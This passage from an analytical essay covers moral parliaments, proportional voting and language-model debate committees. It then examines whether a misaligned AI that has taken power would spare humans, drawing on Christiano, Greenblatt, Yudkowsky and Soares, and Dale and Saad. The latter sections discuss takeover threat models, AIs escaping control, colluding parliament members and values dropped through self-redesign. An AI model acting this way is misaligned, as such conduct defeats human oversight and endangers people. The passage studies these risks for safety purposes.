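The scores are uncertain. The Cassandra Fund aims to raise public awareness of existential threats. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of the fund's benefits by ten, the fund became a favourite under MEC and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. The team also found it hard to agree on the numbers and doubts that some worldviews, especially deontological ones, fit the tool's scoring.

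The tool lends less support to Bostrom's prediction than its name suggests. Under the last two methods, a small worldview keeps some of the money because each worldview starts with its own share of the budget. Bargains that improve on this are fairly rare. If two equal parties have different favourites and neither values the other's, they gain by pooling their money on a shared second choice only if each considers it more than half as good as its favourite. Rethink Priorities expect this to be rare between worldviews that care about different beneficiaries. The tool also can't represent deals in which one side concedes now and the other later.

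*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, adapts the moral parliament to public health. In one case, six hypothetical people with different worldviews divided a grant among five measures against COVID-19. The Borda count gave everything to vaccination outreach, which all six ranked fairly high. MEC gave everything to vaccine research because two of them favoured it so strongly. Approval voting split the money between the two measures, though only half the voters approved of the result. When each person spent a sixth of the grant, the money went to a wider range of measures.

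The researchers then gave more delegates to the two worldviews that strongly favoured vaccine research, and nearly all the methods moved towards it. The bargaining methods moved less because the other worldviews still controlled part of the budget. In this model, a minority is safest when it has a right to a share of the resources, whatever the majority thinks of its projects.

### Proportional rules over many decisions

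Many choices are harder to divide than money. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, considers a group that makes a long series of decisions. If 60 per cent of the people who rate a chatbot's answers dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them, a separate vote on each answer will reject emojis every time. A proportional rule gives more weight to people who have often lost earlier decisions, so about 40 per cent of the decisions should favour emojis.

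One such rule, which the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894, guarantees that if 30 per cent of voters agree on at least one option in every round, they will be satisfied in at least 30 per cent of the rounds. Peters reports an experiment on data from the Moral Machine, a project in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in a crash. The researchers trained a model of each participant's preferences and used the models to vote on new dilemmas. Borda-style voting followed the majority, while proportional rules took several perspectives into account.

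A proportional rule protects a minority without a lottery, deception or bargaining. But it guarantees only a share of the decisions, which may not be the ones the minority cares about. In the version Peters describes, voters only approve or disapprove, so their votes don't show how much is at stake. In the ten-issue example, the party of ten would win about one issue. If the issue worth 100 points to it came first, the majority would win that issue, and the party would win only near the end, on an issue worth one point.

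### Language models as delegates

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a system in which language models act as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, and the others revise it in turn. All the delegates then score the finished answers from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The paper cites the pretended lottery as an inspiration, but the system's final step is range voting.

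Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates' revisions produce good compromises. They showed three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 examples that people had scored separately for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The chatbots' total squared error was 35, 72 and 64 per cent lower, respectively, than that of versions that gave each answer a single moral score. The comparison was unfair to the single-score versions, which saw no examples and could not match three different targets with one number. It does show that a chatbot can learn roughly how each theory would judge an answer, which a parliament of language models would need.

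In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran debates with a system called ADEPT at the University of Oxford. OpenAI's o3 language model played six characters who had to choose a policy for a hospital system with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who needed one. The characters made opening statements, replied to one another and cast secret ballots. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing two characters the second time.

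| Character | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Allocate once |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | |
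| Deontologist | | Allocate once |
| Legal arbiter | | Lottery for ties |

The winning policy ranks patients by their chance of survival and breaks ties with a lottery weighted towards deprived areas and health workers. It won by four votes to two with both panels, although three of the four characters who took part in both debates changed their votes. The policy of taking ventilators from patients whose outlook had worsened fell from two votes to none. If the policy had actually been chosen by lottery, with chances proportional to votes, that option's chance of winning would have dropped from a third to zero.

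The votes changed because of argument rather than vote trading. In the second debate, the legal arbiter argued that English law didn't support withdrawing a ventilator to give it to someone else. The consequentialist then gave more weight to lawsuits, distress among staff and lost public trust, and concluded that reallocation would do less good overall. Its estimate of the consequences had changed, but its moral theory hadn't. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* reports that the characters sometimes cited studies that don't exist. It mentions bargaining only as a possible later addition.

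Language models may also concede too easily to represent a minority well. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between pairs of models on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially disagreed on a third of them, but reached agreement within four rounds in nearly three quarters of those cases. That may be desirable when two advisers are looking for the right answer, but a delegate for a minority theory is supposed to give up votes only in return for something.

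Because Zohny ran one debate with each panel, chance could explain some of the changed votes. *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) measured how much such committees vary across runs with the same setup. Five language models discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and stated their preferences among three options in each round. The researchers ran each committee about 20 times at temperature zero, a setting that many users expect to give the same output every time, and calculated how fast the committee's average preferences drifted apart between runs.

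| Committee, in one health-policy scenario | Divergence rate per round | Approximate growth in the gap from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Same model, different roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5 times |
| Different models and different roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Even identical models without roles diverged. Assigning roles or mixing models increased the instability, but doing both was less unstable than mixing models alone. A moral parliament of language models needs distinct roles because each delegate represents a different theory, so its decision on a close question could vary from run to run.

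Shimao and colleagues found two changes that reduced the divergence. Removing the instructions for the chair, who synthesised the other members' views, reduced it more than removing any other role in this scenario. Showing the models only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 reduced it in all four scenarios where they tried it. But a short memory is a problem in a parliament that trades votes, because a delegate who can no longer see a promise is unlikely to keep it.

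## Whether an AI's weak concern for humans would decide how humans are treated

Bostrom's prediction would matter a great deal if it held among an AI's values. Companies train language models on text that people wrote and then reward answers that people like, so a model may come to care a little about humans even if it cares far more about other things. If such an AI took power from humans and settled conflicts among its values by something like trade, its weak concern for humans could decide how it treated them, just as the minority won issue 1 in the ten-issue example. Humans need only one planet, and the AI would still have much of the universe to use for its other aims.

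This argument combines claims from people who were answering different questions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI may well care slightly about weaker agents and that it would have to give up very little to spare humans. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe learned values that compete and negotiate. John Wentworth has suggested that the parts of an agent may hold vetoes over what they care about. None of them combines these claims into an argument about a parliament of values.

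### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano made the case in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether weaker agents get what they themselves want, and measured it roughly by the share of its resources a mind would spend on this. He estimated that people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on whatever weak agents happen to exist. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, he saw no basis for being confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

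Concern this weak would hardly affect an AI's performance, so training would do little to remove it. Christiano added that an AI with many messy preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Models also learn to imitate people, some of whom are kind, and do better in training if they seem kind. In passing, Christiano came close to the idea of a parliament by suggesting that if an AI resembles an economy of smaller agents, its kindness could be measured by the fraction of them that were kind before they bargained. Despite these arguments, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

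Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts its training data mention. Humans seem to do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and a tribal past.

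In the earlier debate, Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that a list this long makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have accidents of their own and many small influences tend to average out. His argument is more persuasive for aliens that evolved in societies than for AI, because nobody knows which influences in training, if any, would have the same effect.

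Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while people's ancestors were not very clever, and it might have removed their kindness if it had kept optimising them as they became cleverer. AI developers keep training their systems as those systems become more capable. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness made an AI perform worse in training, but agreed that enough training on such cases would eventually remove the kindness.

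More recent estimates differ widely. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that seriously violates its developers' intentions. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. This includes cases where the AI doesn't care about humans but expects somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt later put the chance that the AI itself would be slightly kind at roughly 50 per cent, while a commenter on the notes put it at about 1 per cent. These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

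### What it would care about

A weak concern protects humans only if it is a concern for what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with some humanlike values is very different from one that has all human values at a low weight. They compare the first kind of AI to a humanity with advanced technology, which might want to preserve nature but still change it, for instance so that parasites no longer ate animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter them to suit its other preferences.

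Even an AI that preferred "free people getting what they want" could act on that preference in many different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares give three examples, which they don't intend as forecasts. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might decide that nearly all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

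Soares had made a similar point to Christiano, who thought it made ordinary helpfulness sound harder than it is. Christiano argued that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help normally try something else. An AI that respected humans' wishes to this extent wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for them to see that they don't want to die. Soares answered that people might agree to each of a long series of changes and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved Soares a little towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing humans instead of killing them.

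Christiano seems right that not killing people is a much easier target than giving them a good future. But an AI might miss even the easier target, because a mind that cares about weaker creatures may care even more about some improved version of them. One commenter in the exchange said they might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship.

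Trade could make this problem worse. Suppose that a concern for humans has a billionth of the influence in an AI. The other values would lose ten billionths of what they have at stake if humans were left as they are, but only one billionth if humans were kept in an altered, more convenient version. By the earlier arithmetic, the delegates for this concern could secure about a 10 per cent chance of the first outcome or certainty of the second. If they think altered humans are 90 per cent as good, they will choose the alterations. Every delegate would be acting on its values, but humans would be represented only by the AI's idea of them, not by delegates of their own.

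### What sparing humans would cost

Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. The main drawback of sparing them is delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable, and Christiano guessed that avoiding this would slow it down by something like a month. Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives similar figures. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably take much less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth.

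In vote trading, the majority gives up an issue only if its stake there is less than a share $p$ of its total stakes, including that one, where $p$ is the minority's weight. If an AI's concern for humans has a weight of one millionth, its other values will therefore agree to spare humans only if they lose less than a millionth of their total stakes by doing so. If they would lose a larger share $c$, the minority can secure at most a probability of $p/c$ that humans are spared.

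| Weight of the concern for humans | Cost of a trillionth (brain scans) | Cost of a billionth (living humans) | Cost of a millionth (an impatient AI) | Cost of a hundredth (during a takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | Certain to win | Certain to win | Certain to win | 1 in 10,000 |
| One billionth | Certain to win | Certain to win | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| One trillionth | Certain to win | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |

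The first two columns support the argument. With a weight of a millionth, the delegates for humans could secure a thousand times the resources estimated to be needed to keep people alive. They would not have to use all of it, but they might not get much more than survival. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very weak concern for humans might still boil the oceans, as long as it kept people in shelters.

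The third column covers an AI that wants results soon. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that an AI would lose almost nothing from a month's delay because it will use the universe for billions of years. An AI that heavily discounts the future could lose more than a millionth of everything it values from the same delay. The loss would also be large if several AIs were racing for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, because the one that stopped to protect humans could lose much of those resources to its rivals.

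The last column is the most worrying. Suppose that killing people would raise the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 90 to 91 per cent. Sparing them would reduce the expected fulfilment of its other values by about 1 per cent. To prevent the killing, the concern for humans would need about 1 per cent of the influence, ten thousand times as much as a millionth. Greenblatt accepts that a tiny motivation is unlikely to prevent many deaths during a takeover, though it could prevent them during the industrial expansion afterwards.

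Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), disagrees with this spread of outcomes, expecting either relatively few deaths or extinction. One of Levin's reasons is that humans would fight back, so an AI is unlikely to kill them merely as a side effect of building factories. If that is right, the AI would decide what to do about humans while they could still threaten it, when sparing them would still take more than a small sacrifice.

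### Small shares and fixed exchange rates

Another objection is that someone who cares slightly about something need not spend even a small share of their resources on it. One critic of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Unless this shopper wants variety, they buy only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of their money on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI might prefer that galaxy to the Earth.

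The commenter who doubted Redwood Research's estimates gave the example of an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid this. The commenter thought that such an AI would accept a small delay for the sake of humans. But a galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, which are worth a hundred trillion points, so the AI would kill everyone if the delay meant losing even one such galaxy.

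A parliament avoids this result because it gives the concern for humans a share of the influence, however large the universe turns out to be. If the AI found a thousand times more galaxies, the delegates for humans would have a thousand times more to offer in exchange for the Earth. Greenblatt replied to the critic that people often care in this proportional way, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The critic agreed that people and parliaments of smaller agents care proportionally, but didn't think a typical AI that learns from rewards would. So even if sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, we can't conclude that it would spare them unless we also assume that its values share power.

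### Other plans for humans

In the ten-issue example, one minority had a special interest in issue 1, but an AI could have several minority values with a special interest in humans. Someone asked Christiano why an AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people wouldn't also pick up a trace of their other desires, such as the desire to enjoy power over others or the suffering of enemies. Christiano replied that training gives an AI much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans. The questioner suggested that training several AIs against one another, or trying to teach them a sense of justice, might give them a reason to develop it.

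Christiano's original argument set such preferences aside, since it addressed the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. But the estimate of a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths included cases where the AI had its own plans for humans. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill most people, but does not consider the chance negligible. Training makes humans very prominent to an AI, so it could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from this cause at about 4 per cent, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably want something less specific.

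A second party with an interest in humans would change the bargaining. Suppose that delegates who want to leave humans alone have two millionths of the influence and delegates who want to remake them have one millionth. The majority hardly cares and will trade its votes on the issue to both parties on the same terms. If each party uses all its influence to obtain these votes, the first gets two thirds of them. If a lottery weighted by votes decides the issue, humans have a two-thirds chance of being left alone. If the side with the most votes wins, humans are left alone, but they would be remade if the sizes of the two parties were reversed.

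The less a minority has to give up to win the majority's votes, the more the result depends on which minority is larger. The two minorities could also compromise, perhaps by altering humans only a little. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something close to this when they say that an AI's other preferences would distort a small concern for humans. An argument based only on how little the AI would give up by treating humans well cannot rule out this outcome.

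### How an AI would settle its conflicts

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of learned values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is created by rewards and becomes active in certain situations. For example, seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend, and over time this produces a friendship shard.

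Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, which resembles a parliament, but they don't think most shards are agents that could negotiate. They estimate that a typical shard pursues goals about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Real negotiation would come later, once the AI could reflect on its own values and change them.

An AI's values may reach an agreement too late to protect humans. In a story by Turner, developers train an AI to value diamonds. The AI also acquires a weak value, or "shard," for human approval, which is most active around humans in settings like those of its early training. The AI takes over the world and kills everyone. Its shards don't agree on a consistent set of goals until afterwards, and the agreement includes only those active at the time. Turner wanted to show how an AI could keep valuing diamonds, so humans didn't have to survive for the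 story to make his point. But the story also shows how a weak value could be left out of an agreement that might have protected it.

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models some agents as committees that act only when every member agrees. In discussing the post, Wentworth suggested that the parts of a human mind usually have a veto over decisions that directly affect what they care about, which might explain why people refuse to put a price on things they hold sacred. A veto would give a weak concern for humans more protection, because the concern could block a plan to kill everyone regardless of its weight or what the other values offered.

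In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth later reported Soares's objection that if the parts of an agent can make contracts with one another, they will tend to do so until the agent acts as if it had a single set of goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment that this conclusion depends on a rule under which the agent refuses any trade that one of its parts ranks below what it already has. Agents that follow other rules might have no reason to make such contracts.

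Contracts wouldn't necessarily harm a part that started with a veto, because it could refuse bad terms. But it is less clear why an AI would give a veto to a concern it acquired by accident in training. Every other value would presumably have a veto too, including values that would be worse served by waiting a month for the sake of humans.

The choice of process can therefore decide by itself how humans are treated. Suppose the concern for humans has a millionth of the influence, sparing humans sets the other values back by a billionth of what they have at stake, and none of them favors doing anything else with humans.

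| How the AI settles conflicts | Whether the concern for humans wins |
|---|---|
| The strongest value decides everything | No |
| The most votes win, and the other values vote together | No |
| A real lottery, with trades that bind | Yes |
| Each value controls its own share of the resources | Yes |
| A weighted average of scores rescaled to the same range | Yes |
| A weighted sum with fixed exchange rates | Only if human lives count for enough against galaxies |
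| Any value can veto a change | Yes, while it keeps its veto |

Bostrom's parliament uses the rule in the second row, but its delegates believe it uses the rule in the third. An AI that could examine its own decision process would probably notice that this belief is false, and the second row would then apply. Bostrom proposed the arrangement for making decisions under moral uncertainty, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce it.

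Even under one of the favourable rules, the AI might never act on such a small concern. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI with enormous industrial capacity might be better at it. Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motivation would fail, for this or another reason such as impatience or a race, at about 20 per cent. If that figure also applies when the AI itself is slightly kind, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the AI would be kind and that its kindness would be enough to save humans from the industrial expansion.

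### Whether the concern would last

An AI that can redesign itself or build a successor can also decide which of its values to keep. The Boston workshops raised this as the problem of ensemble stability. A concern for humans that had a millionth of the influence could hardly prevent its own exclusion, even if the other values gained only a billionth of their stakes from excluding it.

Some kinds of concern for humans would be easier for an AI to leave out of a successor than others. A commenter on *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, compared a simple aversion to the disgust many people feel at picking up insects. They may not want to lose the disgust, but they will happily find or build something else to pick up the insects. They might want to lose it if it kept interfering with their other goals. An AI that was merely averse to harming people could likewise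 build a successor without the aversion, while an AI that cared what happened to people would have a reason not to.

Even if an AI genuinely preferred to give people what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect that preference to survive once the AI starts to reflect on itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, explained to Christiano how a value could disappear without anyone rejecting it. People once cared about gods and about spirits that made the crops grow. Their descendants stopped caring about the spirits because they no longer believed in them, not because they decided to be cruel. Habryka expects ideas such as "existing agents" and "preferences" to change just as much when a superintelligent AI thinks them through, in ways that few humans would endorse.

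Christiano doubted that people would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they reflected for long enough, and thought most people would find the suggestion implausible. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee where its reflection might lead and steer away from results it found horrifying. This is a good reply if kindness has substantial influence over how the AI changes. It is less reassuring if kindness has only a millionth of the influence, unless that influence can be traded for control over the process. The AI would then have to recognise the danger before it had finished redesigning itself to suit its other values.

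Competition could remove AIs' weak concern for humans even if no AI chose to remove it. If AIs repeatedly build new AIs and compete for resources, the ones that spend nothing on humans will have a slight advantage, which could add up over many generations. The AIs could prevent this by agreeing early not to compete in that way. The weak concern would then depend on a bargain among AIs as well as a bargain among the values within each AI.

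### Building a parliament on purpose

Designers could avoid some of these uncertainties by building a parliament themselves. Dale and Saad (2024) propose one in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, but for a different reason. A powerful AI might abandon the values its designers gave it if it were convinced by an argument that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, whether or not the argument was sound.

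Their solution is to give power jointly to a group of AIs that think in different ways. The members might differ in their design, training data or instructions. They could affect the outside world only through their votes, and the parliament would act only if a large enough share of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably not mislead all the others, so a mistake would usually result in the parliament doing nothing. Human overseers could then correct or replace the members.

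Dale and Saad imagine three copies of GPT-4 trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. To test them, the designers give them made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The designers then ask the copies to vote on whether to kill a person, who unknown to them doesn't exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. If killing requires a unanimous vote, one refusal is enough for the group to pass the test.

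How much this protects people depends on how different the members are. If each had a 10 per cent chance of voting to kill and their mistakes were independent, all three would do so in one test in a thousand. If they always made the same mistakes, all three would do so in one test in ten. Three copies of one model could easily be closer to the second case.

This parliament protects people by letting a single member stop an action by refusing to agree, whereas Bostrom's lets a minority get its way by trading votes. Dale and Saad warn that discussion and deals might make decisions easier for humans to understand, but could also lead to groupthink or collusion, or give one member too much influence. A member who cared more about something else could trade away the vote that would have saved the person. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might instead require members to reason and vote independently,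 or have one chamber that debates and another that doesn't.

The designers of a parliament could settle several matters that the argument about a weak concern leaves to chance. They could reserve a seat for human interests, give it a real veto and let humans overrule the other members. They could also make promises binding by having the system carry out both halves of a deal at once. None of this would require a pretend lottery. But they would still have to train a member that cared about humans in the right way, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do. They would also have to stop the members from getting around the votes.

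The two proposals also apply in different circumstances. Designers can enforce a parliament's rules only while they control it. The argument about a weak concern involves an AI that has already escaped such control, so humans could rely only on whatever values and decision-making habits training had left in it.

Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach suits only situations where waiting is safer than acting. It would work badly in combat or for driving on a motorway, and a large parliament that needed everyone's consent might never act. They suggest that designers could make the approach more competitive by training a single AI to predict the parliament's decisions and act on them. That AI would be easier to use, but the veto would become something the model had learned and might later drop, rather than a rule that designers could enforce from outside.
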